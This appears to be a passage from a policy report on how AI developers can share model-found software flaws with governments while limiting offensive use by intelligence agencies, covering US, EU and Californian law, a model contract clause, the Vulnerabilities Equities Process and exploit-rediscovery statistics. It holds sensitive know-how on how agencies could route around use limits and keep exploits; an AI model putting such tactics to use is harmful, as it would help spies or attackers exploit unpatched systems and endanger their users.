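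Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry and has some of the most experienced model testers in any government. It also works with British intelligence and defence agencies. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, contains both hackers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks, so Britain, like the United States, has this conflict within one agency. Britain has at least been open about how its intelligence staff got Mythos, so a developer who gives the institute a model knows who else may use it and can set terms accordingly.

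The EU's AI Office is the least likely of these bodies to use a report for hacking, because it is part of the European Commission, which has no foreign intelligence service. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reporting to national authorities could bring a report closer to a government that employs hackers. The office is also a poor choice for reporting a vulnerability in American infrastructure, because it can't order anyone in the United States to patch anything.

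California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and national security. Its staff are emergency managers, so someone else would probably have to assess a technical report.

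The European and Californian duties mostly concern incidents, where something has already gone wrong. A developer whose model finds thousands of flaws in a laboratory test has discovered a capability, which would not usually count as an incident by itself. The developer's risk assessment would probably mention the discovery, but in less detail than a capability report would. Developers in all these places still depend largely on voluntary arrangements to warn defenders early enough to prepare.

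### How expected offensive use deters reporting

A developer that expects an agency to exploit its report can say nothing, wait until the flaws are fixed, or send a summary too vague to be useful. An independent researcher can publish everything at once so that no agency gets an advantage, but this also informs criminals. The worst response for defenders is for a company to stop testing its model for dangerous abilities, because it then has nothing to report and nobody gets a warning.

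Companies that sell abroad have the most to lose. A German hospital may not want an AI model from a company whose findings help American spies get into German software. The company also relies on foreign software makers to accept its flaw reports and give it access to their code. Customers may leave because they believe the agency could misuse a report, even if it never has.

The clearest example of this effect is Microsoft, because it cut back its early warnings in 2025 without proof that any recipient had leaked one.

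There is less evidence that fear of American offensive use has stopped anyone from reporting to American agencies. Most doubts about Gold Eagle concern other things. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said companies may hesitate to disclose unpatched flaws because they don't know what legal protection they would get. Officials said the clearinghouse depended on a 2015 law that shields companies that share information about cyberthreats. That law was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Moussouris's objections concern leaks, staffing and the Treasury's lack of experience.

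Anthropic's behavior is evidence against a strong deterrent effect. It reportedly sent engineers to help the NSA prepare offensive operations, and it agreed to join Gold Eagle just after its dispute with the administration over foreign access to its models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). But the government had recently forced Anthropic to switch off its newest products, which gave it reasons to cooperate that don't depend on trust. Independent researchers, volunteers who maintain free software and foreign developers have less to gain from pleasing the US government, so a reporting channel is most likely to lose them.

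The agency that misuses a report may not be the one harmed by the misuse. Suppose a channel receives 100 warnings a year, the low end of the 2024 estimate, and an intelligence agency gets one good exploit from them. If the news leaks and ten senders drop out, defenders lose ten warnings a year. The agency keeps its exploit, while CISA has to deal with attacks nobody warned it about. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentive. An agency has reason to restrain itself only if it values future reports and expects people to find out what it did.

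Excluding intelligence agencies entirely could also mean losing useful information. The NSA watches foreign hackers and may know that one of them is already using a flaw, which would make the patch far more urgent. It can share that knowledge after reading only the basic finding and the name of the affected product. A sensible arrangement would therefore give the NSA the same short summary as other agencies and ask what it knows, while the working exploit goes only to the people writing the patch. Even the product's name helps an attacker a little, so the maker should receive the summary before any agency does.

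### Testing for hidden copies

A civilian front desk protects very little if it forwards reports to an agency with hackers. Before sending anything sensitive, a developer can ask the receiving office to answer these questions in writing:

- Who runs the computer system that will hold the report, and who pays them?
- Which people with access are on loan from intelligence, military or police agencies?
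- Which working groups, mailing lists and shared databases receive reports automatically?
- Who checks a finding when the office lacks the expertise?
- Which laws or agreements allow another agency, a court or an allied government to obtain a copy?
- Will the office ask the sender before giving a copy to anyone new, or at least tell the sender afterwards?

The question about checking is easy to overlook. An office with strict rules on sharing can still send every difficult report to the NSA for a second opinion, because its staff consider that part of their own work rather than sharing.

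Next, the developer can send a harmless report, such as one about a capability already public, and ask a few weeks later for a list of everyone who opened it. If the list includes an agency that the written answers left out, the office doesn't know where its reports go. The developer can also word each recipient's copy slightly differently, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person who received it. This wording method catches careless officials and journalists' contacts better than spies, who have no reason to show anyone what they have read.

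If an office can't answer, the developer should assume that the report will reach the agency best able to use it for an attack, and write it with that agency in mind. The NSA may read about a flaw reported to Gold Eagle, GCHQ may use a model given to Britain's AI Security Institute, and a report to California may end up in Washington. These risks don't justify withholding the bare finding, but the receiving office's testers should examine exploits and methods on the developer's premises, so that the office has no copy to forward.

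## Limiting what the recipient may do with it

Once an office has a report, the sender depends on use restrictions, which are rules in law or contract that limit how a recipient may use what it receives. No existing rule reliably keeps an intelligence agency from using a report offensively, although some come closer than others. Most limit the purposes for which the agency may use the report, but let the agency judge whether its own purpose is allowed. A rule that forbids a particular act, such as running an exploit on a computer without its owner's permission, is harder for an agency to interpret in its own favor, but lawmakers have seldom written one.

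### The US information-sharing act of 2015

One American statute comes close to banning offensive use of reported flaws. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to encourage companies to warn the government and one another about cyberthreats. Companies that follow its procedure gain protection from lawsuits, and agencies must keep what they receive out of public-records releases. The act, which is in the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2018) chapter, lets federal agencies use the information "solely for" these purposes:

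- protecting a computer system, or the data in it, from a threat or a flaw
- identifying a threat, its source or a flaw
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism
- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating, disrupting or prosecuting certain crimes, such as hacking, fraud and espionage

A separate clause bans every other use. Breaking into a foreign ministry to read its mail isn't on the list of permitted uses, so on a plain reading the NSA can't use a flaw reported under the act for ordinary espionage.

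The list itself contains some exceptions. An agency could use a reported flaw to get into a terrorist's phone and stop a specific attack, or to disrupt a criminal gang's servers, and many senders would accept both uses. The purpose of "identifying" a flaw is vaguer because the act doesn't specify whose system the flaw may be in or what the agency may do next.

Other exceptions come later, among the rules for interpreting the act. Nothing in the act is to "affect the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities", and the defence secretary keeps a separate authority to respond to foreign cyberattacks. Under another rule, the act neither authorises uses outside the list nor changes an agency's existing authority for them. A sender's lawyer would read that as confirming the ban. An NSA lawyer could reply that the agency had authority to spy long before 2015 and that the act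 didn't change that authority. The wording doesn't settle whether the ban on other uses or the exception for intelligence prevails.

The act also spreads copies of shared information across the government. To get protection from lawsuits, a company that shares information electronically must generally use a system at the Department of Homeland Security. That system has to pass the information on in real time to other departments, including Defense, which contains the NSA, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Defense receives this information even though Congress barred the president from letting Defense or the NSA run an additional intake system.

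A sender can attach its own conditions to the information, and any company that receives it must obey them, but the act doesn't require federal agencies to do the same. It requires audits, and penalties for officials who knowingly break its rules, but it doesn't give the sender a right to sue.

### Which parts of a capability report the act covers

Congress wrote the act for "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe such things as a flaw, a way to exploit one, or a way to defeat a security control. Some parts of a capability report fit that definition much better than others.

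| Part of the report | Do the act's limits apply? |
|---|---|
| Unpatched flaw or exploit | Yes, the definition names both |
| Elicitation method | Probably, if it explains how to exploit a particular flaw; doubtful if it is general advice on prompting |
| Safeguard bypass | Unclear, because the act's "security controls" protect a computer system, while a model's safeguards mostly protect other people from the model |
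| Bare finding and test scores | Doubtful, because they describe an ability and not a flaw or an attack |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear finding | No, unless it also concerns a threat to computers |
| Access to the model | No, because access isn't information of this kind |

The act therefore best protects information about individual flaws but does not cover access to the model, which is more useful to an attacker than any single flaw.

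Flaws sent to Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, are a harder case. The law firm's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies unsure whether the act fully covers their participation to look for protection elsewhere, such as in the contract terms for taking part. The act's limits on use might apply even where its protection from lawsuits doesn't, because the limits cover anything a company provides to the government under the act, while the protection also depends on the channel used to send it. A sender should ask Gold Eagle to confirm in writing that it will treat a submission as shared under the act.

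As of early December 2026, the act is in force only until 11 December. Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) describes a February extension to 30 September. A stopgap then moved the date to 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

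A longer renewal is stalled in the Senate. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, will support a long extension only with new curbs on CISA, the cyber-defence agency, which he says has threatened free speech. The administration wants a renewal without conditions.

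A lapse in the act wouldn't free agencies to exploit information they obtained while it was in force, because the act continues to cover that information. A flaw reported after a lapse would not get the same protection, so a sender who can choose when to report has reason to check first whether the act is in force.

### The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act

In Europe, security experts asked for an explicit ban on offensive use and didn't get one. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022 to set security rules for products that contain software. Its draft gave makers 24 hours to report any flaw that attackers were already exploiting, often before a patch exists.

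In October 2023, dozens of experts from companies, universities and campaign groups warned EU lawmakers in an open letter that the reporting duty would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which some agencies might use for spying and hackers might steal. They also expected the duty to discourage researchers from reporting flaws to makers. They asked lawmakers to drop it or, failing that, to forbid agencies to use or share the reports for intelligence, surveillance or offensive purposes, and to require a report only after a patch was available.

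The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the 24-hour deadline and left out the ban. Instead, it limits how much a maker has to reveal before there is a patch. Makers have had to report since 11 September 2026, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they do so in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw, the maker sends an early warning, including where it sells the product.
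2. Within 72 hours it adds general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, and indicates how sensitive it considers the information.
3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a fuller description, with the flaw's severity and whatever it knows about the attacker.

Each report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally forwards it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is on sale. The team can delay forwarding on security grounds, especially when the maker asks. In rare cases even ENISA gets only an outline at first.

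This is safer than the experts feared, because the full description can wait until after the fix. The duty also applies only when a malicious attacker is using the flaw, so it doesn't cover a flaw that a developer's model finds in a laboratory test. China's 48-hour rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited.

Strong models can often work out how to trigger a flaw from a general description, and the law doesn't expressly forbid a government to try this with the early description it receives. Each country also chooses which team receives the reports, and the law doesn't require it to choose one without links to an intelligence service. Spain's intelligence service, for example, runs CCN-CERT, one of that country's response teams.

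### Confidentiality under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act relies on confidentiality. Authorities that receive companies' information under the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. These duties also cover information that developers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office.

Keeping a report confidential doesn't prevent offensive use. An agency that exploits a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so it could obey a secrecy rule while using the flaw to break into computers. The rule helps only by reducing the number of people who see the report.

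The act also leaves national security to the member states. It doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a European intelligence service can run a model for espionage without following the act. That exemption doesn't entitle the service to read the AI Office's files. But if a national authority holds a copy of a report, its country's laws may let the intelligence service demand that copy.

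### Limits in a contract

American developers who want more limits than the 2015 act provides must negotiate them in their own agreements, signed before access begins. Executive Order 14409 does not define its "use" requirements for early access. Even a clear definition would have helped little, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

A signed agreement is better, but courts offer weak remedies if the government breaks it. A company that sues the US government for breach of contract can usually win only money. If the dispute involves secrets, the court may not decide the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a case about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled for neither side on the disputed claims because deciding them could have exposed military secrets. A developer that suspected the NSA of misusing a report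 would need evidence that only the NSA has.

A company's real leverage is that it can stop supplying the model, and the administration has tried to remove that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed three days after the order, directs agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

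Press summaries make the memorandum sound stricter than its text. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes it as barring vendors from disabling deployed systems, but the president addressed it to agencies, so it affects companies mainly through the contracts they sign. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum's ground for termination is a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with its policies, which don't mention contractual limits on use.

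An agency's promise not to hack with a model seems compatible with the memorandum's text, because it doesn't let the vendor switch anything off. A model trained to refuse hacking requests is a harder case, since an agency could argue that the training prevents use. An agency could also argue that a vendor who insists on limits is obstructing the memorandum's aim of making the best models available "without delay".

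Agency heads can exempt a company for up to a year at a time, including for testing and sharing threat intelligence. A company that loses its contracts could therefore still exchange warnings with the government.

The memorandum bars the agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, but none of these limits concerns hacking foreign networks. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a list of prohibited uses, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new one has no such list. The president ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain limits or permissions that outsiders can't see.

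All of this concerns AI systems that agencies depend on, not written reports, so a developer can still attach conditions to a report. If government testers need to use the model, the developer can give them temporary access on its own servers. That keeps agencies from coming to rely on the system, so the memorandum's demand for uninterrupted use has less to apply to.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

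The memorandum followed a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The Pentagon had been using Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

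The government went far beyond ending the contract. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the president and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on non-military work, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

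The government argues that it must control the tools its forces rely on. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In a statement on the litigation, the institute adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also accuses the government of punishing it for its opinions.

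Courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". Lin called the government's record "slim" and also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

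On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the case.

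Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned foreign hacking, which the company reportedly helped the NSA prepare for, so the dispute can't show how officials would react to a ban on offensive cyber use. Setting limits can still be expensive for a company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, a loss few smaller developers could survive.

The Pentagon's argument is serious when soldiers depend on a system in combat, because a refusal at the wrong moment could kill them. It is much weaker when a company volunteers a report to help defenders. The company could have stayed silent, and no operation fails because an agency has to find its own way into a foreign network.

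Nguyen, a former NSA official, thinks the dispute left open who should set the limits, and that Congress should set them. He is concerned with surveillance and weapons, but his reasoning also applies to reports. A statute would give every sender the same protection, including researchers who have nothing to bargain with. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this administration to follow it. Both want Congress involved, which would also make it harder for a president to change the limits alone.

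### What treaties forbid

No treaty bans cyber operations outright. Governments generally accept that the UN Charter's restrictions on force apply online. In 2015 a group of UN experts also agreed on voluntary norms, including one that encourages responsible reporting of security flaws. Breaking into a foreign ministry's computers to steal documents is usually a crime under that country's law, but no general treaty forbids it, and intelligence services do it routinely.

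Biological and chemical weapons are different because nearly every state has joined the treaties that ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid members to develop, make or stockpile such weapons. A member government that used a developer's warning to build one would break the treaty, even if its agreement with the developer allowed it. Since 1990 it has also been a crime under US law to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon.

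Both treaties have to allow vaccines, antidotes and protective equipment. Article I of the biological convention therefore allows germs and toxins in types and quantities that are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. It separately bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work.

In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in the *New York Times* that the United States had been testing how far the protective purpose could stretch. They described three secret projects:

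- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, using harmless material, to learn how well it spread its contents.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It produced harmless bacteria similar to anthrax.
- In Jefferson, the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to make a genetically altered anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

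The US government maintained that all three were defensive and lawful. Some officials had worried at the time that the bomb project broke the treaty. It is the hardest to defend because the ban on delivery devices has no protective exception. The best argument for it is that the CIA designed its copies for testing rather than hostile use. Jefferson fits the treaty's wording better, since a vaccine test needs only a small amount of anthrax, but another government that discovered the project might well have suspected a weapons programme.

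Each project tried to find out whether an enemy could do something and whether existing defences would hold, and a capability report raises the same questions. If a developer reports that its model can design an anthrax strain that defeats vaccines, a biodefence laboratory has a respectable reason to make it. If it did so, the developer's warning would have led a government to create the strain, possibly without anyone breaking the law.

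The chemical convention has inspectors and limits each member to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft agreement in July 2001 that would have added inspections. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention but still ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. A developer should take some comfort from the treaties, because they make weapons work illegal and disgraceful, but it should still leave recipes out of its reports.

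A protective-purpose rule is harder to apply to software than to germs. An inspector who finds a tonne of anthrax knows that nobody needs that much to test a vaccine. But an inspector can't tell from a working exploit what it is for, because the same short program can be used to test a patch or to break into a ministry's network.

### A model clause

A clause for a reporting agreement should therefore forbid specific acts as well as limit purposes. In plain words, it could provide that:

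1. The recipient will use the report, and anything it works out with the report's help, only to warn people at risk, test and repair systems, and prepare defences.
2. It will not use a reported flaw or method on any system without the owner's permission, or make any weapon or dangerous agent that the report describes, even for a defensive reason.
3. It will share the report only with offices named in the agreement that have accepted the same terms. Contractors and allied governments need the sender's consent.
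4. It will pass every unpatched flaw to the product's maker within five days of receiving it, unless the sender has already done so.
5. If a law, a court or a superior requires it to depart from these terms, it will tell the sender first wherever the law allows.
6. The terms cover copies and notes, and continue after the agreement ends.

The second item matters most. It also requires the government to give up the most, because it would stop police from using a reported flaw to shut down a criminal gang's servers, which the 2015 act permits. A sender that accepts such uses can list them as exceptions and name the official who must approve each one. A civilian testing office gives up very little by signing, since it doesn't break into other people's computers. An intelligence agency's refusal to sign is useful information, and the sender can respond by limiting that agency to a short summary.

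An agency could still keep to the letter of the clause and defeat its purpose in several ways.

**The agency finds the flaw again.** The report mentions a flaw in the part of a browser that displays images. The agency runs its own model on that part, finds the flaw and records it as an independent discovery. The first item covers this, but the agency can claim it would have looked there anyway. Before opening the report, the agency could give the sender hashes of its files on flaws it already knows about, which would at least let it prove later what it already had.

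**The agency describes an attack as defence.** Since 2018 the US military has had a policy of "defending forward", or disrupting attacks at their source, including on foreign networks. A clause with only the first item might allow this as a way of preparing defences. The second item rules it out unless the agency persuades the owner of an intermediate system, such as a hosting company, to permit it.

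**The recipient keeps the test exploit.** Engineers often need a working exploit to check that a patch blocks it. They can store it afterwards in case the flaw returns, and a hacking unit can copy it years later, when some users still haven't installed the patch. The agreement should set a date for deleting the exploit.

Limits on sharing a report don't stop the recipient from transferring the people who have read it. A tester could read the report, transfer to the hacking unit the following month and still remember where to look, without any document changing hands. The sender can ask for a waiting period before such transfers, although an agency short of skilled staff will resist one.

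**The agency can delay the start of its deadline.** If it must report "confirmed" flaws within five days, it can take three months to confirm one. The fourth item therefore counts from receipt, and the maker can check the flaw for itself.

**The agency reinterprets the clause in secret.** Its lawyers conclude in a classified opinion that the president's authority over intelligence overrides the clause, and secrecy rules then stop them from telling the sender. Before sending anything sensitive, the sender can ask the agency's chief lawyer to state in writing that no existing opinion or order overrides the clause. If the lawyer won't, the sender should give the working exploits only to the software's maker.

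## Deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a US agency that learns of a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about is supposed to consult other departments before keeping it secret. The designers of the process expected a modest number of flaws, each worth discussing, but an agency with a strong AI model can now find several dozen for $20,000.

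The process grew out of a classified directive on cybersecurity that President George W. Bush issued in January 2008. Officials from several agencies spent the next two years writing the first rules, which took effect on 16 February 2010. The White House revived them in 2014, the year of Heartbleed, and published a full charter in November 2017. By then the government had lost control of some of its own hacking tools, and The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to growing concern about hoarded exploits.

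### The 2017 charter

The charter is the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, police or national-security work. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. **Entry.** The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known if its maker is aware of it, even when nobody else is.
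2. **Submission.** The agency that found it notifies the secretariat, which the NSA runs, as soon as practicable. The agency describes the flaw, names the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
3. **Notice.** The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day.
4. **Objections.** An agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or disagree. If any disagree, their experts have seven more to reach a consensus.
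5. **Decision.** Disputes that remain go to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and decides by majority vote if it can't agree.
6. **Appeal.** An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council's committees.
7. **Action.** If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. The board reconsiders every flaw it keeps once a year.

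Ten bodies sit on the board: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. The NSA and Cyber Command are part of Defense's delegation and the FBI is part of Justice's, so the agencies that hack don't have an automatic majority. But the NSA runs the secretariat and probably knows more than any other participant about what an exploit can do.

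The criteria fall into four groups. On defence, officials consider how widely the product is used, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to offset the risk of disclosure alerting attackers to it. On intelligence and policing, they consider how useful the flaw has been or could be, and whether another method would work. The other two groups concern relations with industry and with foreign governments. The charter doesn't weight the criteria, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts.

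Officials also have options between disclosing a flaw and keeping it. They can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, warn allies in secret, or inform the maker indirectly.

The largest gap is an exception for flaws covered by agreements with partners or by sensitive operations. The details of the exception are in a classified annex. The agency catalogues these flaws itself and reports them to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many there are. An agency may avoid a vote by signing a secrecy agreement with a foreign service or a seller of exploits. Under some contracts, an agency can also use a flaw without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the method because it hadn't bought the technical details.

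The charter is also only executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes governing federal disclosure of zero-days by law instead.

### Flaws from Gold Eagle and from an agency's own AI

If the sender has already told the maker about a flaw, the flaw counts as publicly known and stays out of the process when it reaches Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the process applies. The charter covers any unknown flaw the government "obtains knowledge" of, however that happens. Read literally, it would require a federal official who opens a Gold Eagle submission to send the flaw to the NSA's secretariat, which some senders want to avoid. Officials could reasonably reply that a flaw submitted for repair needs no decision about secrecy. They haven't published a rule on this,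 so telling the maker first is again safer.

Telling the maker about a flaw also takes it outside the VEP, even though it can still be exploited until the maker fixes it. An agency that obtained Anthropic's list of reported flaws, most of which were still open in November, could exploit the unpatched ones without asking the board. Nobody has shown that an agency has done this. To prevent it, the government would need a rule on using reported flaws, because the VEP decides only whether to disclose them.

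Flaws that an agency finds with its own AI should go through the same review as any others, since the charter makes no exception based on the tool used to find them. In June, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complained that Executive Order 14409 covers how the government measures AI discovery of flaws but not how those flaws reach defenders. The order did create the clearinghouse, but it doesn't require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds.

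An agency could also avoid the process by delaying when it counts a flaw as discovered. Models produce long lists of suspected flaws, most of which nobody has checked. If the duty to submit begins when a person confirms a flaw, an agency can leave the list alone until it needs a way into a particular target. It could also delete the list and run the search again later. Under a better rule, the duty would begin when the model produces a working demonstration, and the agency would have to log every search.

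### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The risk of keeping a flaw depends heavily on whether someone else finds it independently, which is called rediscovery. Most arguments about rediscovery go back to two studies from 2017.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on rare access to the records of a private group that develops exploits. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had made each underlying flaw public. They removed the exploits that had died each year and counted the share lost. In the median year, outsiders had exposed 5.76%. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years. The yearly losses varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

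They also estimated that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years after discovery, although a quarter last no more than about 18 months. Nothing about a flaw, such as the type of error or whether the code was open source, reliably predicted how long its exploit would last, so a review board can't use these traits to judge which flaws are likely to stay secret.

The 5.7% figure may be too low for a board's purposes. Half the exploits in the lifespan estimate lasted no more than 5.07 years, which is equivalent to a steady loss of about 13% a year. That estimate covers 127 exploits whose flaws were either still secret or exposed, while the 5.7% figure also includes exploits whose status was uncertain and others that stopped working when programmers happened to rewrite the code. A board deciding about a flaw that is likely to stay in the product should probably use something nearer 13%.

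The other study looked at flaws that people had reported to software makers. Its July version, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017), described more than 4,300 of them and put the share that at least two parties found within a year at 15% to 20%. People still quote that range, but the October revision, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software.

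The studies' results differ mainly because they count different events. Ablon and Bogart started with a secret stock of flaws and measured how much of it became public. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports of flaws that were already on their way to being fixed. People hunting for rewards often search the same popular products with the same tools, so they are more likely to find the same flaws than a private team working on something obscure. More than 60% of the duplicates in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But a patch shortens the time in which a second person can report a flaw, so counting duplicates may understate the risk of rediscovery for a flaw that an agency keeps secret for years.

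Neither study measured how often a hostile government secretly finds the same flaw, which is what a board most needs to know. Hanno Böck argued on his blog, hboeck, that nobody could calculate this from one group's records, because it would require everyone else's discoveries too. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point but notes that public discovery may overstate the risk from adversaries. It could just as well understate the risk, since a spy who finds a flaw has no reason to announce it.

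In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-days, put their average shelf life at closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Nine of the exploits in Ablon and Bogart's data came from outside sellers, and those that died had lasted about 17 months on average. Flaws that an agency buys may therefore be less exclusive than those it finds.

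### Leaks and thefts

An adversary that can steal an exploit doesn't have to find the flaw itself. After the Shadow Brokers put the NSA's EternalBlue exploit online in April 2017, two hostile governments used it within eleven weeks. The first attack was WannaCry in May, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea. In June, Russian military intelligence hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya spread through networks using EternalBlue, a second leaked NSA exploit and stolen passwords. The passwords meant it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones. The attack crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among others, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

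Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group had most likely seen the tools in an attack and copied them.

The most recent thefts were from a contractor, Trenchant, a unit of the American defence company L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and close allies. In October 2025 its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, whose customers included the Russian government. According to the Justice Department, he received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency and cost the company $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

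A month later Google's researchers described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. A surveillance company's customer used parts of it first, followed by suspected Russian spies attacking Ukrainians and then criminals in China. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least some of it. Nobody has publicly established how the kit got out, so this case is weaker evidence than the guilty plea. Still, both cases suggest that securing the NSA's own computers isn't enough when contractors hold the same material.

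A leak can also expose an agency's whole stock of flaws at once. If outsiders rediscover 6% of a stock of 100 flaws in a year, the agency loses six, whereas a thief with the right password can take all 100 in an afternoon. Gold Eagle's pool of unpatched flaws carries the same danger.

### Working out whether to keep a flaw

A board can combine the two risks. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds the flaw in a given year and *l* the chance that it leaks. The flaw stays exclusive for a year with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *l*), and the chance that another party has it within *T* years is

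1 − ((1 − *r*)(1 − *l*))^*T*.

The table applies this to three years of secrecy. The 5% chance of a leak and the 60% rate of rediscovery are both assumptions. The 60% rate represents a future in which many people run strong models over the same code.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Basis | Someone else has it within 3 years, no leaks | Same, with a 5% yearly chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
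| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart's yearly rate | 16% | 28% |
| 13% | Their lifespan estimate | 34% | 44% |
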